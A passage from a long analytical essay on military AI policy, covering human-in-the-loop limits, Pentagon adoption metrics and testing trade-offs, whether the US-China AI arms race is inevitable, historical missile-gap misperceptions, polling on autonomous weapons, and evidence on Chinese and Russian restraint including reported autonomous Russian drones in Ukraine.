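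Danzig also has little faith in keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve the use of force. Most commanders now see a battle through screens, so the machine they are supposed to check also supplies their information. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) describes a hypothetical case in which software blames Russia for a North Korean cyberattack on the American power grid. A person would still decide whether to retaliate, but would be considering the wrong country. Scharre and Steckler put more hope in human control. If Danzig is right, a rule requiring human approval can't make up for weak testing.

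### What the 2026 strategy measures

Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, object that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy judges success by how fast the Pentagon adopts new technology, "not by reliability or performance". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth told the department's AI office to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for its main projects and report on them at least monthly.

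Adoption is a much weaker sign of quality when soldiers' superiors have orders to adopt AI than when soldiers are free to drop tools that work badly. Performance is also hard to measure. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, observes that "Faster is easy to measure; however, better is not". People can at least in principle check whether a model has recognised an enemy vehicle, but it is harder to judge whether a language model has produced a good campaign plan.

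Abou-Elias and Hartung recall that after the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors said laser-guided weapons could destroy one target with one bomb. Congress's audit office found that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones.

Commanders may have good reasons to value Maven, the AI software they used in the American campaign against Iran, but the number of targets it helped them strike is not evidence that those were the right targets. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee in May that the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare, and that the question was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users. Kane and Chaudhry reply that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in the campaign were correct.

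### How much time testing costs

Hegseth's answer to his critics is that the country can no longer wait a decade for contractors "to deliver a perfect system" (Washington Times, 2026). Few of them are asking for a perfect system. A better argument for his position is that any testing standard gives up some time in return for some safety, and a standard that suits peacetime may not suit the eve of a war. Spending a year looking for rare faults would do little harm if the war is ten years away, but could be disastrous if it is next spring.

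Delay can also lead to innocent deaths, as Work argued. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that a commander who passes up a more precise but less proven AI tool shares the blame. But he doesn't firmly favor speed, because he also thinks a simple, predictable system can be preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands.

A counterargument is that some testing saves time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testing a system takes three months and that, without it, there is a 30% chance of a fault that forces the military to spend a year withdrawing and redesigning the system. Skipping the tests then adds an average delay of 3.6 months, so testing is quicker if it catches every such fault. If it catches only half of them, it takes three months and saves an average of 1.8.

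After a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British jet over Iraq in 2003, the US Army ordered its batteries off automatic mode, according to Breaking Defense, giving up some of the speed that automation was supposed to provide. But Kane and Chaudhry note that the Patriot failed despite decades of testing. Danzig thinks military tests will always miss things because nobody can rehearse what an enemy will do. This strengthens the case for learning from systems in use, but it is also a reason to design them to fail safely.

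Frontier models are the hardest case for the counter-reply because their makers update them every few months, so a three-month trial could use up most of a version's useful life. Kane and Chaudhry agree that testing once and deploying forever no longer works. They also point out that much of the delay comes from steps other than testing. Certifying that software is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and a new engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance. Shortening those waits could save a lot of time without fielding untested models.

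### What Washington would do differently

Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security certification, which checks whether software endangers the network it runs on, by making it provisional by default for models that change quickly. They would still require a strict, independent evaluation of whether the software does what its seller claims. They want Congress to fund testing centres, partly outside the Pentagon, to compare each new version with human analysts on classified data, try to fool it, and measure how carefully operators check its output at wartime pace. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* also calls for continuous comparison of models on shared tasks.

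Steckler would accept more risk outside testing. He wants the Pentagon to invest in small, specialised firms, experiment more and discard failures quickly. But he would modernise testing instead of gutting it, because trust "will ultimately dictate the scale" on which soldiers use AI.

Scharre and Danzig would also try to influence rivals. Scharre, who denies that there is an AI arms race, wants American officials to stop saying there is one, because such talk encourages others to cut corners. He thinks visible spending on testing and safety research would be more convincing than declarations. Danzig wants Washington to work with its opponents on reporting accidents and planning for them. Scharre admits that China and Russia may not engage in good faith. The United States can test its own systems without their cooperation, and where unreliability is a military weakness, it benefits from testing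 even if its rivals don't test theirs.

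## The case that the race is a choice and not a necessity

The United States can test its systems without China's cooperation, but it may need that cooperation to leave a race. People who say the race is a choice therefore have to show either that a country does better by not racing even when its rival races, or that both countries could stop together. Which of these they need to show depends on what their opponents mean by calling the race inevitable.

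### Three meanings of "inevitable"

A technology can spread without a race. Mobile phones reached every army in the world, and no government had to cut corners to get them first. Some people who call the AI race inevitable mean only that the technology will spread whatever anyone does, and there is good evidence for this. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, describes open-source models consistently catching up with the leading ones within months, which gives second-tier states access to advanced AI. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either.

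A stronger meaning is that the rivals' incentives leave no other rational course. Each government does better by racing, whatever the other does, as in the earlier example where both sides skipped their tests. The case for accepting more risk relies on this meaning, which applies only to each government acting alone. If each could check on the other, both could stop, so together they could avoid a race that neither could avoid alone.

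Often, though, people who call the race "inevitable" mean only that it is likely. A prediction that the race will happen gives nobody a reason to join it. A doctor can expect a patient to keep smoking without thinking that the patient has to.

Much of this argument started with a phrase from a 2015 open letter, which called a global AI arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Its signatories, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, which would have been pointless if a race was coming whatever governments did. They meant that once one power started, the others would have strong reasons to follow. The phrase sounds like a reason to hurry when it is quoted without its condition, but the signatories were arguing for stopping before anyone started. That argument is harder to make now that major powers are openly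 developing such weapons.

### Whether racing pays

Heather Roff, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks the idea of an AI arms race "misrepresents the competition going on among countries" (quoted in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), in its introduction to her essay "The frame problem", explained that AI is many technologies, probably most of them not military, and that she considers the arms race comparison inaccurate and potentially dangerous. If she is right, there is no single contest to win or lose, and a government could hurry with drone defences while taking its time over targeting software. But her argument is about AI as a whole, so it doesn't rule out a race in one kind of weapon, just as the many civilian uses of nuclear physics didn't prevent a nuclear arms race.

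Other critics object that the AI race has no finish line. The Lowy Institute essay makes this point about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) makes it about AI in general, although its main subject is weapons. On its own the objection is weak, since the nuclear arms race had no finish line either. The case for racing depends on whether the benefits of a lead, while it lasts, outweigh its drawbacks.

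Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that AI is not clearly an arms race because "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly". In her view, the visible racing by companies and governments doesn't prove that they are in an arms race, just as a room full of champions playing chess isn't necessarily a tournament. Her argument is about AI development in general, but it challenges the claim that incentives leave countries no choice. If going fast doesn't benefit a country, that country has a selfish reason to slow down, whatever its rival does.

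The law professor Gilad Abiri reaches a similar conclusion about regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, leaves aside whether "arms race" is a good description and asks whether dropping safety rules brings the security it promises. He calls the belief that it does the "Regulation Sacrifice", and says it rests on three promises:

- that a country which deregulates will gain a lasting lead;
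- that deregulation speeds up innovation;
- that the result will make the country safer.

He rejects all three. Against the first promise, he says that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He accepts that the technology will spread, and argues that it therefore makes little sense to give up safety rules permanently for an advantage that will be gone in months. Against the second, he argues that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD rather than killing the car industry. Against the third, he warns that unregulated AI would soon give adversaries better tools for information warfare and later give many more people the means to make biological weapons.

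Abiri's best point is the one about short leads, but it is weaker for military AI than for AI in general. A lead of a few months could be enough if war breaks out during those months. The gap between two countries' best models is also weak evidence of which army uses its models better. The same figures could also be used to argue against pausing, because a country that paused for thirteen months might lose most of its lead.

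The most recent of these arguments is about superintelligence rather than weapons now in use. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say that a country racing to build superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of what it built. They argue that war becomes more likely because automation leaves less time to decide in a crisis and because a state that expects to fall permanently behind might attack while it still can. They accept that a race could happen, but deny that one is clearly under way or that the United States has to start one.

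Rendall and his colleagues also answer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who recommended in 2024 that the United States compete fiercely, partly because it could use some of a "healthy lead" to make AI safe. This is probably the best safety argument for racing. They reply that it assumes China wouldn't attack first and Washington would use the time for safety. The second assumption matters for weapons too, because a lead allows more testing only if somebody decides to use the time that way. In his memo, Hegseth treats the American lead as something to extend.

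Few of these critics want the United States simply to stop. Peter Quaranto, writing for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute about military AI, opposes an "unfettered" race and suggests voluntary safeguards that countries could adopt alone or in pairs before they are ready for a treaty. Rendall and his colleagues want countries to share safety research, since none of them gains if a rival loses control of its AI. Kritski and Almeida acknowledge that going further is hard because Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would help the other.

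### How talk of a race can start one

In the security dilemma described earlier, the trouble began when one state bought interceptors. It can begin with less than that, because a mistaken belief is enough:

1. Officials in country A come to believe that country B is ahead in some technology, or soon will be.
2. A spends more and relaxes its rules to catch up.
3. B, which had not been racing, notices the spending and the speeches and speeds up.
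4. A's officials see B speeding up and conclude that they were right.

By the last step the belief is true, and people in A have little reason to ask whether it was true at the start. To find out, they would need to know what B was doing before A reacted.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applies this reasoning to AI in general. She argues that American AI companies and their investors warn about a Chinese victory to win support in Washington, but that Chinese leaders hear the warnings too. If they believe that whoever comes second will be permanently subordinate, their logical response is to catch up or to stop the leader, perhaps by seizing Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

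Her main evidence is about chips. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need. In May 2024 China also announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. But this was the third such fund in a decade, so China had been paying for chip development well before the American controls of 2022, which may only have sped it up. The controls were also actions, so the episode is better evidence for an ordinary security dilemma than for a race that began with words.

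Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and his colleagues, who quote him, add that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They say the United States doesn't always act as if it is in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

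Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how technology executives spread the arms race story. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, used it in an essay opposing safety regulation. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the story "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. Citing the political scientist Jack Snyder, Rendall and his colleagues see a resemblance to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

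Even if all of this is true, the military argument mostly stands. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about superintelligence, and someone could accept it and still think that China is competing hard in drones. China's 2017 plan already treated AI as an international competition, and the Chinese armed forces are working on military uses, so Americans did not make up the competition in weapons. The four-step loop applies more easily to weapons, since it requires only that Chinese planners take American statements seriously, which is their job.

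### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The United States has twice spent heavily to close a gap that did not exist. In the mid-1950s, its intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range bombers by the end of the decade, but the Soviets built fewer than 200. Forecasts from early 1960 then put the Soviet intercontinental missile force at well over a hundred by mid-1961. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), citing Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND Corporation analyst, reports that the Soviet Union had four such missiles in 1961, all at one site. The United States had about forty at the time.

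The first two steps of the loop did happen. Officials believed the Soviet Union was ahead when the United States led by ten to one, so they rushed to build missiles. The Bulletin article argues that this hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. The third step is less certain. By the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles, but it is hard to know how many it would have built anyway. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had also helped cause the original mistake by boasting of missiles he didn't have.

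The US Army and Navy were right to doubt the missile gap, although they were competing with the Air Force for money and so were not neutral. The Bulletin article says that officials sidelined their objections.

A bluff like Khrushchev's might work even better with AI. According to the article, the AI expert Missy Cummings has warned that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily, and that others might then spend heavily trying to match something nobody can do. American satellites settled the argument over missiles by photographing launch sites. An enemy's AI is much harder to observe, as Work pointed out, so a false belief that there is an AI gap, or that there isn't one, could last longer.

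### How Americans react to a rival's weapons

The loop's second step depends on people dropping their objections to a weapon when they hear that a rival has it. Pollsters have asked Americans about this directly. In 2018 Brookings surveyed adult internet users:

| Should the United States develop AI for warfare? | No mention of rivals | If adversaries are already developing it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 45% |
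| No | 39% | 25% |
| Unsure | 32% | 30% |

Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Opinions changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on them. An earlier poll found a similar pattern, with support rising by 15 percentage points and opposition falling by 14, though fewer than half were in favour even then.

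Experiments can give firmer evidence than such polls, because researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and can attribute any difference in their answers to it. The best-known experiment began as a reply to the political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) asked a version of her question with added scenarios and found that opposition weakened when the weapons were more useful militarily than the alternatives. According to the Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that people's moral qualms "go away" if adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology.

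Carpenter was not persuaded, and responded in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). The two studies may answer different questions. Carpenter asked what people think of the weapons, while Horowitz asked what they would accept under pressure. Horowitz's question matters more for the argument about racing.

*AI on the Battlefield?*, a later survey of 2,500 Americans, finds that people who perceive more competition from other countries are also more likely to support using autonomous weapons. But this is a correlation, and people who already like such weapons may be more likely to see competition. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy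 was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Respondents in all four countries reacted similarly to the information about risk, while the enemy's identity made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict Horowitz, because who the enemy is and what weapons it has are different things. But the results suggest that honest information about errors could also change opinion.

Someone can sensibly oppose a weapon that nobody has and want it once an enemy has it, so the shift in the polls doesn't show that people are easily fooled. But that reasoning gives a lot of influence to whoever tells the public what the enemy has, and in 1960 the people doing so were wrong.

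### When the rival really is building

The best reply is that some rivals do build first, and dismissing a real threat can do as much harm as believing in a false one. Kritski and Almeida present the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of fear leading to limits on a dangerous technology. The United States had given up its offensive biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme until it was the largest in history. Western governments had suspicions but learned how big the programme was only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. By then, they had done little for more than fifteen years to prepare for the diseases it was turning into weapons.

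That programme went ahead despite American restraint, and American talk of a race didn't cause it. A false belief may still have contributed, since Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior officials, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

The case helps supporters of racing less than it seems to, though, because the United States had other ways to deter a biological attack and would have gained little from building its own germ weapons. It needed better intelligence and better defences instead. But there may be no such substitute for military AI. If only AI can stop a mass drone attack, a country that waits for proof that its rival can launch one may be too late to build a defence.

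Werner accepts that public alarm would be reasonable if China were fully committed to an AI race and the United States lagged behind. In 2024 she thought China was about a year behind in the most advanced AI. Abiri's figures still put the United States ahead but suggest a much smaller gap, which makes Werner's argument less reassuring.

A country can also be justified in racing against a rival that turns out not to be racing. The Bulletin article says that American scientists were "surely right" to push for an atomic bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Hitler had decided that June against a crash programme. It is harder to defend carrying on in the same way once the original reason has gone. According to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), the physicist Edward Teller calculated in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all complex life.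 His calculations were flawed, but physicists kept worrying until the first test, and fear of a German bomb was part of the reason for accepting such risks. The test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and Japan, which was still fighting, had no serious nuclear programme.

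## Whether China and Russia are less constrained than the United States

Outsiders can check at least part of the claim that China and Russia have fewer scruples about military AI. They can look at what a government has promised, what the law requires of it, who could hold it to account, whether its officers trust the technology, and what it has done in war. The answers can differ a lot for the same country. A government can make promises that nobody can enforce, or promise nothing and still hold back because its generals expect the weapon to malfunction.

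### What the governments have promised

In its official statements, China accepts more limits on military AI than the United States does. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) calls for weapons that use AI to stay under human control, with people able to suspend them "at any time". It also urges countries not to use the technology prematurely. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 likewise calls for human control "at all times", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported that a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, repeated the demand in March 2026. He had been asked about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so he had an incentive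 to present China as the more careful country.

The promise looks smaller in the detail. In July 2022, China (2022) proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which a treaty could ban, and "acceptable" ones, which countries would regulate. The ban would cover weapons that have all five of these traits:

- lethality, meaning a charge big enough to kill;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task;
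- no means of stopping the weapon after it starts;
- indiscriminate killing, whatever the conditions or targets;
- evolution, meaning that the weapon teaches itself new abilities beyond what people expected.

Hardly any weapon would meet this description. Elsa Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, examined an almost identical list that Chinese diplomats had presented in 2018. She pointed out that no military seems to want a weapon it cannot stop, and that an indiscriminate weapon would break the law of war anyway. A drone that hunts and attacks soldiers without human approval would escape the proposed ban if it had a working off switch, if it attacked only people carrying rifles, or if it stopped learning when it left the factory.

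The conditions for "acceptable" weapons are stricter. Such weapons can be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. But each country would choose its own measures for meeting these conditions. The Chinese proposal also has no clear rule for weapons that fit neither category. A drone that flies beyond radio contact and then picks out a tank is not "acceptable", because nobody can suspend it, but it also lacks at least one of the five traits that together would make it "unacceptable". This is the kind of drone that an army facing heavy radio jamming most wants.

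China's proposal for a narrow ban could be a first step. China modelled it on the treaty protocol on blinding lasers, which also dealt with one narrow and unusually nasty type of weapon. But Kania thought Beijing was presenting itself as a supporter of the campaign for a ban while continuing to develop a broad range of autonomous weapons. In The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls the Chinese position "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

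Russia has promised less and been more open about it. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov argued that existing international law fully covers autonomous weapons and needs no updating, according to Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*. But he listed human control among the subjects for further work, so Moscow doesn't reject the idea outright. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the newspaper that Russia objects to premature bans, not to rules as such. He said Moscow worries, among other things, that a treaty aimed at "killer robots" would also cover highly automated systems already in service.

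Like Russia, the United States prefers to rely on existing law, applied through testing and legal reviews of weapons. It has offered non-binding guidelines instead of a treaty. Kozyulin considers the Russian and American arguments similar, with different emphases. Judged by their diplomacy alone, Russia and the United States are about equally unwilling to accept new limits, while China is willing to accept a limit that would constrain it very little.

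The United States has detailed public rules, in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on how its armed forces develop and use autonomous weapons. Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent in 2020. The PLA might have a secret one, but a secret rule would not reassure other countries, and nobody outside the government could complain when an officer broke it.

### Lawyers in the chain of command

The governments of the United States, China and Russia all accept that the law of war applies to weapons that use AI. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions. Kozyulin says these duties apply however automated the weapon is. Legally, the three countries therefore differ mostly in who applies the rules.

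American commanders get advice from uniformed lawyers in the Judge Advocate General's Corps. According to Kania, the PLA has no directly comparable career for lawyers and much less practice in applying the law of war to real operations. She also found that Chinese military writers discussed the legal and ethical problems of autonomy less often than Americans did. This was beginning to change. Some Chinese officers with legal training wanted lawyers placed directly in the chain of command, and in September 2019 the PLA's Academy of Military Science held a conference on the legal problems of military AI.

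Having military lawyers makes someone more likely to ask whether a strike is legal, but doesn't guarantee a good answer. The United States had plenty of them in August 2021, when it killed ten civilians in Kabul. Kania also describes a Chinese practice of "legal warfare", using the law to constrain and discredit opponents while avoiding its limits. More military lawyers could help with that too.

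### Who could enforce a promise

The United States differs most clearly from China and Russia in how far courts, legislatures, the press and companies can check the government's use of military AI. The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party, not of the Chinese state. The Party decides what counts as enough human control and can change that standard without persuading an independent court, a legislature or a free press. Chinese companies are in no position to resist either. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to help the state's intelligence work on request, whereas the American company Anthropic was able to refuse some of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 and go to court over the dispute.

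Kania doubted that Beijing would turn its published principles on AI ethics into real constraints. She pointed to the Party's use of AI for social control and repression, including in Xinjiang, where she says it enabled crimes against humanity. This is strong evidence of how the Party behaves when nobody can stop it, but weaker evidence of how the PLA would treat a weapon that might misfire.

Since March 2022, Russians have risked prison for spreading what the authorities consider false information about their army's conduct. Anyone in Russia who learns that a Russian drone has killed the wrong people therefore has good reason to keep quiet.

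A government that answers to nobody can forbid a weapon as easily as allow it, and China's leaders have a selfish reason to be strict. They have long insisted on centralised control of the military, and Kania thought they might be unwilling to give up control even to individual officers, "let alone machines", for fear of losing the Party's "absolute command". She considered it all but certain that Xi Jinping would remain in the loop for decisions about nuclear weapons.

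Robert Work, and later Hill and Gerras, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They expected authoritarian rulers to automate because they distrust their soldiers. Both predictions are reasonable. Rulers may want machines because soldiers can refuse orders, but a party that wants to control everything also has reason to fear a machine that might do something nobody ordered. The evidence doesn't yet favour Work's prediction. Kania found no clear sign that the PLA was more inclined than other militaries to remove people from decisions. But she was writing in 2020, and she warned that the PLA's view could change if human involvement became a handicap.

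American accountability has limits too. Congress can question the Pentagon's AI chief in public, but Kane and Chaudhry pointed out that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were right. Outsiders in the United States can ask questions and publish what they learn, but they often can't get answers in time to intervene.

### Whether Chinese officers trust the machines

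Armies may also hold back because they think a weapon won't work. To look for such doubts in China, Bresnick (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI, published between 2020 and 2022, for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. He concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing and using it. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. They were writing for other Chinese specialists, so they had little reason to shape what they said for foreigners.

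They were hopeful about AI in the long run but surprisingly distrustful of existing AI. Some wrote that it could not tell combatants from non-combatants. Others worried that nobody could explain or predict its behavior, that enemies could fool it with misleading inputs, or that people might lose control of it and a conflict would escalate. They feared that it could kill civilians and hit their own side. At least one explicitly urged caution in using it for military purposes.

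Several of the complaints were about the PLA itself. Some authors shared Ferguson's view that China has too little combat data for training AI, and thought its exercises were a poor substitute. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Other authors thought the PLA's technical standards and its testing and evaluation were not good enough. Most authors believed the United States was ahead. Researchers at Tsinghua University called Chinese military AI "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thought was probably an exaggeration.

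Bresnick acknowledges that he doesn't know whether the writers had any influence or knew about the PLA's most secret work, and that censorship may have removed some articles and toned down others. Because openly criticising the PLA can harm a career, he sometimes treated a recommendation to improve something as evidence that it was weak, which is sensible but involves some guesswork. He also chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they don't show how common such doubts are in the PLA. Still, 59 out of 130 is a large share, and it is some evidence against the idea that the PLA has no qualms.

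These doubts have not stopped the PLA from buying AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied thousands of requests the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for AI to help with command, intelligence and targeting. Many of the doubters in the earlier study also wanted China to press ahead, because they saw AI as its best chance of catching up. Kania worried that this desire to catch up would leave too little time for safety and testing, and that officers who had never been in combat would expect too much of the technology. In the United States, too, specialists warn about unreliable systems while the Pentagon orders more of them.

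The Chinese authors mainly feared that military AI would lead to lost battles, loss of control or an accidental war, although some also mentioned civilian deaths. Such self-interested doubts can restrain an army as well as moral ones can, but only while the technology is unreliable. If AI becomes good at hitting its intended targets, these reasons for caution will fade, and only moral limits, if there are any, will remain.

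There is less evidence about Russian officers, and most of it comes from their behaviour. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says Russia is already using AI-equipped Geran drones against Kyiv, although automatic target recognition still makes many mistakes. According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), he expects Russia to build more of these drones in 2027, as well as cheap cruise missiles, and says it wants to put AI in both. Errors over Kyiv kill Ukrainians, not Russian soldiers, so Russia has little selfish reason to avoid them. Its use of the drones there despite their mistakes suggests that it doesn't have strong scruples about such errors either.

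### What Russian drones have done in Ukraine

China has no recent wartime record, so the best substitute evidence is its arms exports. Kania reported in 2020 that Chinese companies had made more than 90% of armed drone sales, including to militaries that American firms could not or would not supply. That suggests Chinese companies have fewer scruples about whom they sell to. Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, warned in 2019 that Chinese manufacturers were advertising drones as fully autonomous. But the advertisements are weak evidence that the drones can operate that way, and even weaker evidence that the PLA would allow it.

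In April 2026, two unnamed American officials told the New York Times that both China and Russia were experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions by itself. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, reports that the officials said China was developing systems that would let dozens of drones coordinate attacks without human input, and Russia was building Lancets that could choose their own targets. Lancets are drones that circle over an area before diving onto a target.

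The officials may well have seen secret intelligence, but the story describes no wreckage, test or document that others could check. Their claim also concerns experiments and development, not use in battle. The public evidence therefore does not establish American officials' allegation that the Lancet uses autonomous targeting.

The evidence is better for a cheaper Russian drone, the Molniya. Russia tested a new version in the Zaporizhzhia region between May and July 2026. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones* reports that Ukrainian investigators told the New York Times the system could make the final decision to strike without a person, whereas earlier AI-guided drones had generally needed a pilot to confirm the target. On 6 July, one of these drones killed three people near a petrol station, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets.

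Russian operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station, and it then picked its exact target, most likely some propane tanks. According to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, investigators concluded this after finding that the recovered drones had small Nvidia computers on board but no communication antennas, which made air defence commanders suspect that nobody was steering them. One computer was unencrypted. Its software and stored images showed that somebody had trained it to recognise particular kinds of target, including petrol station equipment, according to Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești*.

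Reports about other Russian weapons vary in strength:

| Weapon | What it reportedly does | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Circles and picks its own target | Two unnamed American officials (Frenkel and colleagues) |
| Molniya, 2026 test version | Picks the exact object to hit, after people choose the area | Ukrainian analysis of wreckage, software and images (Deschide.md) |
| V2U | Flies and selects targets autonomously, though it also has a two-way data link | Ukraine's military intelligence agency (International Business Times Australia) |
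| S-71M missile | May use AI for guidance | A recovered Nvidia computer (Mint) |

Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making Russia look reckless. But Ukraine's domestic intelligence agency let reporters see two of the damaged guidance systems, so the Molniya claim rests on physical evidence as well as testimony.

According to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, however, the German news agency DPA reported in November 2026, four months after the petrol station attack, that experts still saw no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. This disagreement may be partly about definitions. If the investigators are right, the Molniya meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, because nobody has to approve its final target. It would not count as "fully autonomous" if that term is reserved for weapons that also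 choose where to search for targets.

The petrol station attack is evidence of Russia's disregard for civilians, which Russia has also shown with weapons that contain no AI. It doesn't prove that Russia has no scruples about AI, because people made the worst decisions. Somebody chose to train the software on petrol stations, and somebody sent the drone to one in a city. Fuel can be a lawful target if it supplies an army. A human pilot with the same orders would probably have hit the same place.

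Ukraine jams the radio links between Russian drones and their pilots, which gives Russia a practical reason to let the drones choose their own targets. Russia jams Ukraine's links too, and Ukraine is moving in the same direction. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says he sees AI helping to select and recognise targets practically every time Ukraine shows its drones hitting Russian supply lines at long range, though he expects human operators to remain necessary for years. Two countries with very different governments have both responded to jamming by automating more, so what they target is better evidence of their scruples than how much they automate.

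### What RAND found for the US Air Force

The US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation whether ethical or cultural limits on military AI gave China, Russia or the United States a weakness that an enemy could exploit. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. For the resulting study, *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) interviewed 29 experts, surveyed about 2,500 people in the United States online, and reviewed Chinese and Russian writing on AI. They also checked classified sources to avoid mistakes about foreign programmes, but the published text contains no secret information.

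The team concluded that China and Russia don't appear to have the same ethical concerns as the United States, though it "did not uncover specific exploitable weaknesses" in any of the three countries. Both seemed less worried about their citizens' privacy, for example, and the researchers doubted that Beijing's talk of human dignity was sincere because its proposed weapons ban was so narrow.

The researchers thought, however, that Beijing and Moscow probably did care about reliability and escalation. No leader wants a weapon that enemies can hack or that behaves unpredictably, and the researchers suggested that governments obsessed with central control might worry about this even more than others. Kania makes much the same argument about the Party.

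The team did the research between October 2017 and September 2018, before the full-scale war in Ukraine and before today's frontier models existed, although the study was not approved for public release until March 2020. The researchers warned that it no longer described the current state of the subject. Their main result was also only that they found no evidence of a problem, which is less reassuring than evidence that there was none. They limited that result to "at this time", and they still recommended that the United States stay at the forefront of military AI.

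The survey suggests one reason American scruples might not be a lasting weakness. Respondents objected to autonomous weapons that kill people, but were more willing to allow them if American forces were losing a battle, especially if the enemy was already using such weapons. An enemy planning to exploit American restraint would have to assume that the restraint would continue after the first serious American defeat.

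### Which versions of the claim survive

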